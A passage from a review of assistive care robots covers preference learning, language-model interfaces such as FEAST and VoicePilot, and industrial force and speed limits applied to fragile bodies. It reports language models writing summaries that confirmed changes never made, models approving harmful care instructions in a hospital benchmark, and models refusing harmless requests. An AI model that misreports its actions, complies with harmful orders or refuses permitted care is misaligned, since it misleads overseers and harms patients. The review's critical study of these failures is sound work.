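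Pushes are also imprecise. Someone who presses a cup down towards the table may also tilt it, and the robot then learns to tilt cups. Losey and colleagues tried changing only one weight per push, the weight for the feature that had changed most. In a second study, with 12 people, this led to fewer changes in the wrong direction. The final result was better when both the height and the angle of the cup needed correcting, but when only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less accurately.

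Many people who need help with feeding or dressing can't easily correct a robot by pushing its arm. Someone with a high spinal cord injury can't push it at all. Without a push, the bent path is the same as the planned path, so the formula changes nothing and the robot keeps its factory settings. When someone can push only weakly, the robot learns less from each push, because the path bends in proportion to the force.

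A spasm causes the opposite problem. If a person's arm jerks and knocks the spoon upwards, the software will treat this as a preference for a higher position. A forceful spasm could outweigh several gentle, deliberate corrections. Changing one weight at a time would not prevent this, because the software would update the weight for whichever feature the spasm had disturbed most. Losey and colleagues simulated clumsy corrections but not involuntary ones, and the participants in their studies pushed on purpose, as instructed.

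In principle, the robot can allow for this. Imagine a person who would push the arm away in 60% of deliveries if they wanted more distance, and in 10% if they didn't. Starting from even odds, one push should raise the robot's estimated probability that they want more distance to 0.86. If they also have spasms that knock the arm away in 30% of deliveries, whatever they prefer, the same push should raise it only to 0.66. The robot therefore needs a rough estimate of how often the person has spasms, which may change with medication, tiredness or cold. A simpler precaution is for the arm to yield to every push immediately, but change its weights only after the person has confirmed that they meant it.

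### How much answering people can manage

If pushes are unreliable, the robot has to go back to asking, and *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), a University of Pittsburgh study, shows how tiring that can be. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, whose average age was 45, watched videos of a Stretch robot fetching things in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay.

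The study involved only three settings on a robot that never touched the participants, yet covering every pair of options would have taken 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and by then participants had completed about 41. At roughly 44 seconds per comparison, the full set would have taken almost two hours.

The same people took just over four minutes to fill in an ordinary questionnaire, in which they chose a level for each setting in seven situations. They took just over six minutes to describe what they wanted in their own words, for a language model to turn into settings. Both methods were much less tiring than the comparisons.

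The result is strong evidence against asking about every pair, but weaker evidence against active learning, which is designed to avoid that. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen questions would be too many, though they didn't test this. Bıyık and colleagues used 15 questions per method. At the Pittsburgh pace, 15 comparisons would take 11 minutes. Many people could manage that once, but few would want to repeat it for every task and every change in their condition. Comparing real movements would take even longer. A person who compared each spoonful with the one before could make at most 19 comparisons in a bowl of 20 spoonfuls, and would spend the whole meal judging it.

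People interpret ratings and questionnaires differently, so one person's "slow" can be another's "medium". These methods also work only for things people can name, such as whether the robot should talk, and not for the exact angle of a spoon. It therefore makes sense to ask directly about the preferences people can name and use comparisons for the rest. The diners interviewed by Kashyap and colleagues wanted something similar. They hoped to set some preferences before the meal, with a "teaching mode" for showing the robot what they meant, and expected it to keep adapting as they ate.

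Another objection to collecting preferences in advance is that people may want something else once the task is under way (Newman, 2024). Someone who chooses fast feeding while watching a video may regret it when the robot actually feeds them. Newman's thesis proposes that the robot learn during the task instead, from what people naturally do as they pursue their goals. This would take less effort, but people with very limited movement give the robot fewer natural actions to learn from.

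### Answers that conflict or go out of date

A reward function puts all movements in a single order, so it implies that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real choices don't always follow this rule. Suppose someone likes slow deliveries but ignores small differences in speed, and in those cases picks the quieter one. They are offered A (slow and noisy), B (medium in both respects) and C (fast and quiet). They choose B over A and C over B, because each is quieter and only a little faster. But between A and C the difference in speed is obvious, so they choose A. Each choice is sensible, yet no reward function can reproduce all three. The choice model would treat the inconsistency as error, and the fitted rewards would wrongly suggest that the person has only weak preferences.

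Shankar and colleagues give a different example, of someone who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. This is easier to handle because the person's choices may be consistent, and the formula only needs an extra feature for movements that are both fast and silent. Genuine cycles require a method that treats every pair as a separate question, as the one in the Pittsburgh study did. Such a method needs so many answers because it can't use the answers about some pairs to predict the answer about another. For a tired care recipient, a formula that gets a few odd cases wrong is usually the better choice.

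An apparent contradiction can also mean that the person has changed. The basic methods assume that the weights stay fixed, so old answers count as much as new ones. In the spoon example, suppose the person chooses the faster movement four times in a row, and the robot now assigns "fast" a probability above 0.999. Then their swallowing gets worse, and they start always choosing the slower movement. They will have to choose it seven times before the robot assigns "cautious" the higher probability. A person with ALS could face this every few months.

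The obvious remedy is to discard old data. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) does this when learning which tasks a person wants help with. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, estimates how demanding each task is. The software then compares the tasks people do alone with those they ask the robot to do, using only data from a set number of recent days. Nobody has to answer questions, but the method depends on people doing some tasks unaided, so it would have little to compare for someone who needs help with everything.

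It is hard to say how long the robot should remember a person's preferences. A short memory lets it adapt as an illness changes, but if the person has visitors only once a month, it may forget how they like to eat in company. If someone wants the spoon to move more slowly every evening, the robot needs a feature for the time of day, since forgetting would only make it relearn the same preference each night.

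### Whether it makes the help better

The most direct evidence that following people's preferences gives them better help comes from an experiment by Canal and colleagues, in which able-bodied volunteers found a robot more pleasant when it followed their choices. Their average agreement that it was pleasant rose by about 0.9 points out of 5 for both feeding and the sleeved garment, and by 0.5 for the shoe. The difference for feeding was not statistically significant.

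These figures probably overstate what learning would add. In the runs that ignored a volunteer's preferences, the robot used deliberately different settings, so someone who had asked for slow movement might get fast. A well-designed robot would start from defaults that already suit many people, and the improvement over those could be much smaller. The robot also didn't learn anything in this experiment, because volunteers stated their preferences by ticking three boxes before each task, which takes very little effort. The experiment therefore supports asking people what they want, but it doesn't show whether having them make dozens of comparisons would work better than the three boxes.

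It also gives a reason to be careful with people's impressions of being understood. Volunteers were most often wrong in the task where neither run used their preferences. Some told the researchers they had assumed one of the runs must be following their choices, even though they had noticed little difference and knew that possibly neither was. The same assumption could inflate ratings of how well a robot adapts, including those in the CMA-ES-IG study. A more convincing test would give care recipients a robot with good defaults for some weeks and one that learns for some weeks, without telling them which was which. It would count how often they stopped each robot, corrected it or asked a caregiver to take over.

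## Learning from spoken and written requests

A robot learns only a little from each comparison or push. A sentence such as "come closer, but stay quiet" changes two settings in a few seconds, but the robot's software has to convert "closer" into centimetres. Researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do this. These models usually interpret loose wording correctly, but they sometimes make mistakes, so a designer has to decide how much of the robot's behaviour a model may change.

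### How FEAST handles a request

FEAST, the Cornell feeding system, stores each of its skills as a behaviour tree, a readable diagram of the steps the robot follows and the conditions it checks. The steps have settings, and each setting has a list or range of allowed values. Jenamani and colleagues give three examples for picking up food:

- speed, which can be low, medium or high;
- how long the robot waits before carrying on by itself, from 5 to 100 seconds;
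- whether the robot asks for confirmation first.

When a person types or speaks a request, the software works through four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, receives the request, a short description of the situation, and the trees with their settings. It returns a list of changes in a fixed format. One request can lead to several changes. For example, "always move as fast as possible" affects every tree that has a speed setting.
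2. Ordinary code checks the format, and checks that every step and setting on the list exists. If something is wrong, the code sends the error back to the model, which gets up to three more tries.
3. Further code checks the changes for safety. A new value must lie within the allowed range. The model can also add steps to a tree, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retraction of the arm, and the arm may retract only from positions that the team has tested.
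4. If the changes pass, the robot adopts them. Whether they pass or fail, the model writes a short summary of the outcome for the person.

The language model interprets the request, but engineers decide in advance what the arm may do, so no wording can produce a speed that isn't on their list. A program can easily check whether 7 centimetres is within the allowed range, but it can't check whether the person wanted 7 centimetres, so the arm may still use a safe setting that the person didn't want.

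People can also ask FEAST about its behaviour. The model writes an answer using the current trees, logs of the steps the robot has taken and what its sensors detected, and a record of any failed safety checks.

### Teaching the robot a gesture

FEAST also lets people add their own signal. The person names the gesture and describes it in a few words, such as "shaking my head from right to left". The robot then moves its empty gripper just in front of the person's mouth, and the person records three to five examples of the gesture and three to five of something else. Each recording lasts 5 to 10 seconds, and the software tracks the positions of the head and of points on the face about ten times a second.

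GPT-4o uses the description to write a small program that detects the gesture. The program contains adjustable numbers, such as how far the head has to turn. The software tries ten values for each number and keeps the combination that classifies the person's own recordings most accurately. This matters for someone with a stiff neck, because a detector tuned on other people may classify their full head shake as a twitch.

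Jenamani and colleagues tested the method on eight gestures. Three people without impairments performed them in a wheelchair, with bands restraining their movement. The detectors had an F1 score of 0.90 with personal tuning and 0.63 without it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed gestures and false alarms. The team seems to have scored the detectors on the same recordings it used to tune them, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

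One of the project's two community researchers made two gestures during the home trial, and the detector for each was 83% accurate. With so few recordings, that must mean one mistake in six. One of the gestures was holding his mouth open, which he wanted for social meals and set at five seconds. The other community researcher didn't need this gesture, because the standard detector already required the mouth to be open so wide that talking didn't set it off.

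### Six meals at home

The trial took place in January 2025 in the homes of the two community researchers, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe. Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite. Howe has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head, so the robot puts food inside his mouth. He controls a tablet using a tracker that follows a reflective dot on his nose. Each had three meals with the robot: one alone, one in front of the television and one with other people. One of Howe's meals was just a protein shake, so five of the six involved solid food.

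The robot's success rates, averaged over those five meals, were 89% for picking up food and 93% for delivering it. Across all attempts combined, it succeeded in 106 of 122 pick-ups (87%) and 70 of 76 deliveries (92%). Both people ate until they were full or the plate was empty.

The researchers had to step in 18 times. Eight interventions concerned the web page, nearly all because of a network fault, and seven concerned hardware, including a damaged marker on the mug handle. Two involved the robot's skills, and only one involved personalisation. These counts make the language software look more reliable than it was, because they leave out misread requests that the person corrected. The researchers also answered 20 questions during the meals. Many of these could have gone to the robot, but the page for asking it questions was available only between tasks.

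The figures leave out two meals that the team abandoned. Howe ran out of time for one, and the arm fell during the other, probably because of a drop in voltage. The arm also fell once during the protein shake. Checks on a language model's output don't protect against such falls, which is one reason FEAST also has physical safeguards.

On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, Whitneck's workload averaged 22 out of 100 and Howe's 7, compared with a reference value of 37 from other studies. Both felt more in control with the robot than with their professional caregivers, and Howe found it took less effort to tell the robot what he wanted than to tell his caregivers. But both had worked with the team since 2022 and are co-authors of the study, and each had a practice meal first, so a newcomer could find the robot considerably harder to use.

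Two of the allowed ranges were too narrow for Whitneck. When Whitneck asked for everything to come as close as possible, the robot stopped 7 centimetres from the mouth, which was too far, and an experimenter had to lower the limit to 6. At the social meal, Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds between tasks, but kept watching the countdown instead of following the conversation. Whitneck wanted a "much longer" wait next time, but 100 seconds was the maximum. Engineers could raise that maximum, since a longer pause wouldn't hurt anyone. Changing the minimum distance from the face needs more thought, and when no experimenter is in the room, somebody else needs the authority to change it.

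### A button for sips

By default, FEAST ends a bite when its force sensor registers that the person has taken the food, and ends a sip or a wipe when the person nods. Whitneck tips forward to reach the straw. The software mistook this for a nod and took the cup away too soon, so Whitneck asked for a button to end sips instead. It took five requests to get the settings right. This is what ended each kind of transfer after each request, according to the summaries on the screen:

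| Request | Bites | Sips | Wipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any request | sensor | nod | nod |
| Button for sips | button | button | button |
| Sensing for bites | sensor | sensor | sensor |
| Button only for sips | button | button | button |
| Sensing for bites, but not for sips or wipes | sensor | automatic | automatic |
| Sensor for bites, button for sips, button for wipes | sensor | button | button |

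All of these settings were allowed, so the safety checks didn't block any of them. Whitneck noticed the mistakes because the summaries accurately described the wrong changes.

After the first mistake, Whitneck asked the robot what the default way to end a transfer was. The robot wrongly said it was the button, which had only just replaced the default. Whitneck also asked what the alternatives were, and this answer helped because it gave the options' names as they appear in the robot's settings. The final request probably worked because it spelled out what should happen with each tool, leaving nothing to infer.

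Jenamani and colleagues reasonably present this as a success for transparency, since Whitneck could see what was wrong and keep trying. But an experimenter also explained how to word the requests. Someone alone at home, spelling out each attempt with a head pointer, might well have stopped trying and put up with the nod.

### An occupational therapist tries it

The team also asked an occupational therapist, a health professional who helps people manage everyday tasks, to try FEAST. The therapist had not worked on the system. After a practice meal, the therapist made up ten situations and tried to adjust the robot for each. In one, a person couldn't open their mouth wide and needed the robot to spear food lengthwise.

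This took 13 requests and two questions, and the experimenters intervened twice. The therapist rated the results 5 out of 5 on average and the ease of getting them 4.6, and preferred the adjusted robot to the default in all ten situations. The test suggests that an outsider can learn to use the system quickly. It is weaker evidence that FEAST can meet any request, because the therapist had read the team's list of request types before inventing the situations. The therapist also speaks clearly and knows how to describe a movement, which may not be true of many care recipients.

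Eight of the ten situations needed only one request. In one of the other two, the therapist wanted the wiper 3 centimetres from the face. The third step of the pipeline rejected this, as intended, because it was outside the limits. The software then accepted a request to bring the wiper as close as possible.

### Asking why a person wants something

FEAST translates what people ask for. Shankar and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh, also try to infer the reason for a request, because it can affect what the robot should do. In their example, a person reacts to a robot by saying "that scared me, it's too fast!" The robot should slow down if the person can't move out of the way, but a warning beforehand might be enough if they were only startled.

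The software takes as input an interview about the person's condition and equipment, a description of each phase of the task, and a transcript of what the person said after watching the robot. For each phase, a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, first sorts the relevant facts into the categories of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a standard that therapists use to describe what a person can do, where they do it and what they value. It then writes rules, each with a default, any exceptions and a reason. For instance, the robot might keep a medium distance by default but a large one when approaching the person's side, because a stroke has left them uneasy about anything coming close there.

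The same model turns the rules into decision trees, one for each setting. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a value. For example, "Is the robot approaching the user?" might lead to "slow" or "medium". The robot's ordinary control software can follow these trees, so no language model has to run while the robot moves.

Language models give different outputs on different runs, so the software runs the whole process ten times. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then scores each tree from 1 to 5 on three points: whether every question covers just one observable thing, whether the branches are distinct, and whether every path ends in a valid value. With one tree for each of three settings, a perfect set scores 45. The software picks the set with the highest score, and calls for a human if none of the ten is perfect. The team used a scoring model from another company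 because models tend to give their own outputs higher scores.

The ten adults with paralysis who found the 153 comparisons tiring also tried this method, giving comments of 4 to 226 words. They then read the rules the software made from their comments and mostly agreed that the rules suited them. Two experts traced all 42 rules into the decision trees and found no errors. When the researchers damaged the trees in 360 ways, the judge scored the damage correctly 97% of the time.

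Three occupational therapists also rated the reasoning and the finished rules, and the researchers conclude from their ratings that the rules were safe and matched what people had asked for. The reported percentages measure agreement among the therapists rather than approval. Their scores fell within one point of each other on 93% of the items about reasoning and 90% of those about the final rules.

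The therapists marked the software down for not adjusting settings on the basis of a diagnosis alone, but its instructions ruled out inferring diagnoses that people hadn't given. Care recipients may also find such adjustments presumptuous. The diners interviewed by Kashyap and colleagues wanted a robot to learn their needs and not their disabilities, so they would probably have been glad that the software didn't make them.

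The study's method is still far from use in physical care. In the kitchen videos, a hidden operator controlled the robot's arm. The robot didn't feed or touch anyone, and it never ran the finished rules. The researchers also didn't formally test whether the clinical step improves the results, though they report that leaving it out caused severe logical errors in early trials.

The judge has a more basic limitation, because it is instructed to ignore clinical sense. If a tree had "fast" and "slow" the wrong way round, so that the robot sped up as it approached a frightened person, the tree would still get full marks, because each question would be clear and each path would end in a valid value. The two experts in the study would have caught such a mistake, but they are not part of the software. Outside a study, the person would have to read the rules themselves, or would discover the mistake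 only when the robot moved.

### Commands during the meal

The two systems described above turn a request into a lasting setting. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) instead used a language model to carry out commands one at a time on an Obi, the tabletop feeder already on sale. The person says "Hey Obi" and makes a request, such as for a big spoonful of yogurt. Speech recognition turns the request into text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, writes a short program to carry it out.

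The program can use only a few predefined actions, such as scooping from a given bowl or moving to the mouth, and each follows a fixed path. The model can choose the speed, the acceleration and the depth of the scoop. *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) describes a final check that lowers any excessive speed to within the allowed range. In an early version, the model could pick any speed from 0 to 80 degrees per second, and the arm's speed changed unpredictably. A scale from 0 to 5 worked better.

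Eleven residents of an independent living facility, aged 72 to 91 and not disabled, each tried the system for an hour. They had up to three attempts at each of five tasks. All 11 got a spoonful from one bowl followed by a spoonful from another, and nine got three spoonfuls in a row, but only six got a fast spoonful on the first attempt. Their ratings of the system on a standard usability questionnaire averaged 73 out of 100 and ranged from 50 to 95.

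Some of the failures had little to do with language. Six people had trouble getting the size of spoonful they wanted, mainly because Obi has no camera and dips the spoon to the same depth however much food is left. A newer language model would not fix that, but it might do better with unfamiliar requests, such as mixing two foods. Five people asked for this, and it worked for two, when the model had Obi scoop from one bowl and then another.

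People could also tell the robot to stop, but they shouldn't rely on this in an emergency. "Stop" is one of the actions the language model can call, so the spoken word presumably has to go through speech recognition and the model like any other command, which takes a few seconds. Someone with a spoon pressing on their gum needs a switch that stops the arm directly.

### Requests that leave things out

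Even a clear request may not contain enough information. "Help me with the laundry" might mean carrying the basket or reaching the detergent. PARAssist, the system by Aliasghari and Nejat, learns which tasks a person tends to hand over and uses this to guess what a vague request means. A vision-language model lists up to ten things the robot could do and scores each for relevance to what the person has been doing. The system then multiplies this score by an estimate of how likely the person is to want help with that kind of task.

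Suppose pressing the washer's buttons scores 0.9 for relevance but 0.3 for preference, because the person always does that sort of thing themselves. Picking up a dropped sock scores 0.6 for relevance and 0.8 for preference, because they usually ask for help with tasks that require bending down. Multiplying each pair of scores gives 0.27 for the buttons and 0.48 for the sock, so the robot offers to pick up the sock.

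The researchers tested this on videos of three versions of a laundry scene. The person had previously avoided reaching up in the first, bending down in the second and lifting in the third. At least one of the top two suggestions was suitable in 9 of 10 reaching runs and in all 10 runs of each of the other scenes. Without the preference score, neither of the top two suggestions fitted the person's habits in 7 of 10 reaching runs and 6 of 10 lifting runs. Some suggestions were impossible, such as putting a bottle on top of a washer that had a dryer stacked on it.

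PARAssist offers its guesses as questions, so the person can reject a wrong guess by saying "no", but this takes time. The suggestions took about a minute on average, or a little over 20 seconds with a quicker setting that made more mistakes. Such delays may be acceptable for laundry but not when food is slipping down someone's chin. Nobody has yet tested the method on physical care or with users outside the research team.

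### False explanations and misheard words

Whitneck could correct the button setting because the summaries were accurate, but this was not always the case. When the therapist asked FEAST to deliver bites without waiting for a signal, the summary confirmed the change, but the software had only removed a confirmation page from the screen. A second request had the same result. The therapist then asked whether a signal was still necessary, got a correct answer, and succeeded on the third try.

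Howe asked to signal the end of a mouth wipe by holding his head still. According to the summary, the system would "keep the user's head still" during wiping, which sounded as if the robot would hold him. Howe had designed the gesture and knew it would not, but a new user might have reached for the emergency stop. Howe also received confirmation that the robot would dip apples lightly in ketchup, although FEAST has only one dipping depth for all foods.

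These errors are hard to spot because the sentences are fluent and sound like what the person asked for. The model that writes the summary also receives the original request, which may lead it to repeat the request instead of describing the change. A simple remedy for part of the problem is to have an ordinary program print the exact list of changes, which the software already has by the time the summary appears. The program could print a line such as "Button now ends: bites, sips, wipes." This would be less pleasant to read, but it couldn't report a change that hadn't happened.

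Mistakes can also start before the language model receives the request. One of Howe's requests reached FEAST as "Top show continue confirmation pages", presumably because the speech recognition dropped the "s" from "stop". The robot switched the pages on, which was a valid result but the opposite of what Howe had asked for.

Dysarthria, slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control, is common in ALS, cerebral palsy and stroke, and it makes speech-recognition errors more likely. Shankar and colleagues found that their software coped with small recognition errors from people with mild dysarthria, but they tested only people who could speak or type. Their participants averaged 13.5 out of 14 on a clinical scale of communication. The volunteers who tried VoicePilot weren't disabled. The published results therefore come almost entirely from people whose requests a computer can recognize.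 People whose requests it can't recognize are often people a new caregiver can't understand either. For them, it may work better if the robot proposes a change and waits for them to accept it with a gesture or a single switch.

### Instructions that would hurt someone

A language model may also interpret a request correctly and carry it out when it shouldn't. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that models of the time approved instructions to take away people's mobility aids, among other harmful acts. Such requests are difficult because the wording alone doesn't show whether they are harmful. Moving a wheelchair to stop somebody leaving the room is abuse, but caregivers also move wheelchairs out of the way every night at bedtime.

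The same researchers found prejudice against disabled people in language models. When asked what face a robot should show to someone who was paralysed or blind, an early GPT-3.5 model chose sadness or pity. It also rated blind and paralysed people as less trustworthy partners for a shared task. These models are long out of date, but the finding is still a reason to check any system that gives a model the person's diagnosis, as the Pittsburgh software does.

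Newer models do better, but still not well enough. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 models, each controlling a simulated robot in a hospital room. The instructions included pushing a patient out of bed and refusing water to a patient who spoke a foreign language. On average, 54% of a model's responses violated medical ethics, with individual models ranging from 6% to 98%. The median was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for models that anyone can download. More recent models were safer, and the newest one tested dated from April 2026.

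Extra training on medical text made no consistent difference. Reminding the 17 worst models to behave responsibly lowered their average score only from 90% to 85%, and it made one of them refuse nearly every harmless instruction. Such refusals matter in care because a robot that won't bring water leaves a person thirsty. Claude Opus 4.6, from one of the safest families in the test, refused about a third of the harmless instructions. The scores are approximate because another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 by hand.

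The model in that simulation could freely combine 11 general skills, such as picking things up and moving around the room. FEAST's model can only choose from a short menu of options, none of which would push anyone out of bed, but some permitted settings could still hurt a particular person. The therapist's request to deliver bites without waiting for an open mouth is convenient for someone who swallows easily. But waiting may prevent an accident if the person often chokes, and a caregiver in a hurry could make the same request in the same words.

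## How contact injures people and how robots limit force

A force limit can protect someone from a badly chosen setting or a misread request only if it suits the body the robot is touching. Most of the available limits were developed for factory workers who share a workspace with robot arms. They are based largely on tests of healthy adults, who can feel pain and usually pull away, but many care recipients lack at least one of these abilities.

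### Five kinds of harm

Contact with a robot can injure a person in five main ways:

- **Impact.** The moving arm hits the body, which can recoil. The harm depends on the arm's speed and mass.
- **Clamping.** The robot presses a body part against something behind it, such as a forearm against an armrest or a head against a headrest. The tissue has to absorb everything, because the body part has nowhere to go.
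- **Shear.** A sleeve or washcloth drags the skin sideways, and the layers of skin slide over each other.
- **Overbending.** The robot moves a joint further than it can go. This can damage muscle, tendon or bone without leaving a mark on the skin.
- **Sustained pressure.** Something squeezes the small blood vessels for so long that the tissue starts to die. The result is a pressure injury, or bedsore.

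Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that a sharp edge may only graze a trapped body part if the contact is brief, but will probably cut or stab it if the edge keeps pressing.

A newton (N), the unit of force, is roughly the weight of a small apple. The harm a force can do also depends on the area it presses on. A washing pad that presses with 5 N over 4 square centimetres exerts a gentle pressure of 1.25 N/cm². The same force on a single fork tine with a tip of 1 square millimetre produces 500 N/cm². Spread equally over four such tines, it still produces 125 N/cm² at each tip.

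Pressure is also an incomplete measure of risk. A robot that pulls on someone's wrist through a wide, soft cuff puts little pressure on the skin, but the forearm acts as a lever. A sideways pull of 20 N, 25 cm from the elbow, puts a torque of 5 newton metres on the joint. That torque may harm a stiff elbow but not a flexible one, so a robot that moves limbs also needs limits on torque and joint angle.

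### Limits based on pain

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people. The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, adopted them unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments from its scope, though ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that designers can apply the safety principles to other kinds of robot.

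The limits cover 29 points on the body. These four are from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers:

| Point on the body | Highest pressure if clamped | Highest force if clamped | Allowance for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm muscle | 180 N/cm² | 160 N | double |
| Middle of the shin | 220 N/cm² | 130 N | double |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 N/cm² | 110 N | double |
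| Jaw muscle (face) | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | none |

A robot has to stay within both the pressure and the force limit. The pressure limit comes from an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which a device pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults until they reported that the pressure had become painful. The limit is the third quartile of the pressures they reported, so about three-quarters of the volunteers were already in pain at or below it.

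According to DGUV, the force limits come instead from a review of 180 published sources and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. The doubling for impacts that last less than half a second also comes from older literature.

Newer measurements suggest that pain often starts below the standard's limits. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han and colleagues found that it began at 53 to 148 N/cm² over joints, muscles and nerves, which is below the limits for most such places. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (2026), Lucas, Behrens and colleagues pressed metal squares against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, where the standard allows 150 N, pain began at an average of 20 N with a 7 mm square, 64 N with a 14 mm square and 32 N with a 24 mm square.

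Oddly, the medium square needed the most force. Lucas and colleagues suspect that the load shifts from the skin to deeper tissue as the square gets bigger, but they haven't established why. The averages are rough because there were so few volunteers, but they do show that dividing force by area doesn't predict pain. The results of a later experiment with 37 people, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han and colleagues, 2024), differed considerably from those of other studies because each had used different contact conditions. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that newer German data have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

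Pain is still a sensible basis for limits in a factory, because it normally comes well before damage. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier research in which causing an injury took about three times as much force as causing slight pain. That margin makes the limits cautious, but it is assumed to hold for the people being protected. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* before reporting their tests on 90 men.

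### From a force limit to a speed limit

The standard converts each force limit into a speed limit, because a robot can control its speed but can't predict how hard it will hit someone. The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring between them that represents the soft tissue. It assumes that the robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest.

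1. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum makes this speed v × m_R / (m_R + m_H). The tissue is now at its most compressed, so the force is at its peak.
2. By this moment the two masses together have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. That energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds energy of F² / 2k.
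4. Setting the two energies equal and solving for speed gives **v = F / √(μk)**.

For the forearm, the standard uses a stiffness of 40,000 N/m and a mass of 2 kg. The mass is more than a forearm weighs because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The force limit for a brief impact is 320 N, twice the clamping limit. The robot's mass is taken as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying, so an arm with 7 kg of moving parts and a load of 0.5 kg counts as 4 kg. Then μ is 1.33 kg, and the highest permitted speed is 320 / √(1.33 × 40,000), or about 1.39 metres per second, which is walking pace.

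This result applies only if the forearm is free to recoil. If it is lying on an armrest, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's own 4 kg. They also recommend the lower, clamping limit on force. The standard is ambiguous about a third case, in which the robot traps the arm but detects this and backs off at once. Kirschner and colleagues show that engineers could defend several readings, including the brief-impact limit with either mass. For the same robot and the same forearm, the choice makes a large difference:

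| How the engineer classifies the contact | Force limit | Value of μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief impact, arm free to recoil | 320 N | 1.33 kg | 1.39 m/s |
| Brief impact, arm trapped | 320 N | 4 kg | 0.80 m/s |
| Clamping, arm trapped | 160 N | 4 kg | 0.40 m/s |

The lowest speed is the sensible starting point in care because a care recipient's arm often rests on a mattress or armrest, and a person with weak muscles can't quickly lift it away. The standard already makes a similar allowance for a standing worker's legs, assigning them the worker's full body weight because they aren't free to recoil.

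Even the lowest speed isn't enough by itself, because the formula includes only the energy that the arm carries into the collision, not the force its motors add. An arm moving at a centimetre per second would easily pass the speed test but could still crush a trapped hand if its motors kept pushing, so the motors need a separate force limit. Zanella and colleagues report that the rule for the robot's mass is often too cautious, but in some postures an arm's effective mass is larger than the rule predicts.

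At the forearm's pressure limit of 180 N/cm², a fork tine with a tip of 1 square millimetre may press with only 1.8 N. For that force, the formula for a trapped arm gives a speed of 4.5 millimetres per second, but this figure is only an illustration because the spring model assumes blunt contact. Kirschner and colleagues note that the specification provides no limits for sharp objects and that engineers following it should avoid such contact altogether.

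### The face

In industry, the main rule for the face is to keep the robot away from it. DGUV tells engineers to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head, even if people misuse the machine in foreseeable ways. If engineers can't fully ensure this, they have to minimize such contact and measure it. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

A feeding robot can't follow that rule, since its job is to bring a hard object to the mouth. The table of limits offers little help because its only value for the face comes from the jaw muscle, and it has none for the lips, gums or palate. If a fork pressed with 5 N, the force would be less than a tenth of the limit for the face, but a single tine could exert more than four times the pressure limit.

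The formula gives a rough upper limit on speed for a blunt object. If the same 4 kg robot hits the face of a person whose head is against a headrest, the 65 N limit corresponds to a speed of 12 centimetres per second, using the standard's facial stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The limit for feeding could be quite different, because a spoon has a narrow rim and a lip is softer than a jaw. Designers have to find it by taking measurements with the actual utensil and a realistic model of a mouth.

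### Bodies that the limits don't describe

Skin gets thinner with age, and its layers hold together less firmly. A sideways tug that would only redden a factory worker's arm can lift a flap of an old person's skin, which clinicians call a skin tear. Bumping a bed rail or removing a sticking plaster can be enough to cause one. The standard's table has no limit for shear, or sideways force. A draft report, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, treats sliding contact as a separate class that involves both a pressing and a sideways force. It covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it could eventually help with pulling on sleeves but not with wiping a face.

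Older people also tend to feel pain at lower pressures, according to research that Lucas and colleagues cite, so the industrial limits are probably too high for them even as limits on pain.

Osteoporosis, which thins the bones, weakens the argument that contact hurts before it injures. The threefold margin between pain and injury applies to slight injuries such as bruises, but a fragile bone can break under a load that barely marks the skin. People who have been paralysed for years often lose a lot of bone in their legs, and a leg may break while someone moves them out of bed or stretches the limb.

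A contracture is a permanent shortening of muscle or other tissue that stops a joint from moving through its full range. Suppose someone's elbow no longer straightens, and a robot pulls on the wrist to get the arm into a sleeve. If it pulls with 160 N, the standard's limit for the forearm, at 25 cm from the elbow, the torque would be 40 newton metres, about the same as hanging a 16 kg weight from the wrist with the forearm held level. That could do serious damage even though the force is within the limit. A therapist can measure how far the elbow straightens, and the robot needs to stop short of that angle.

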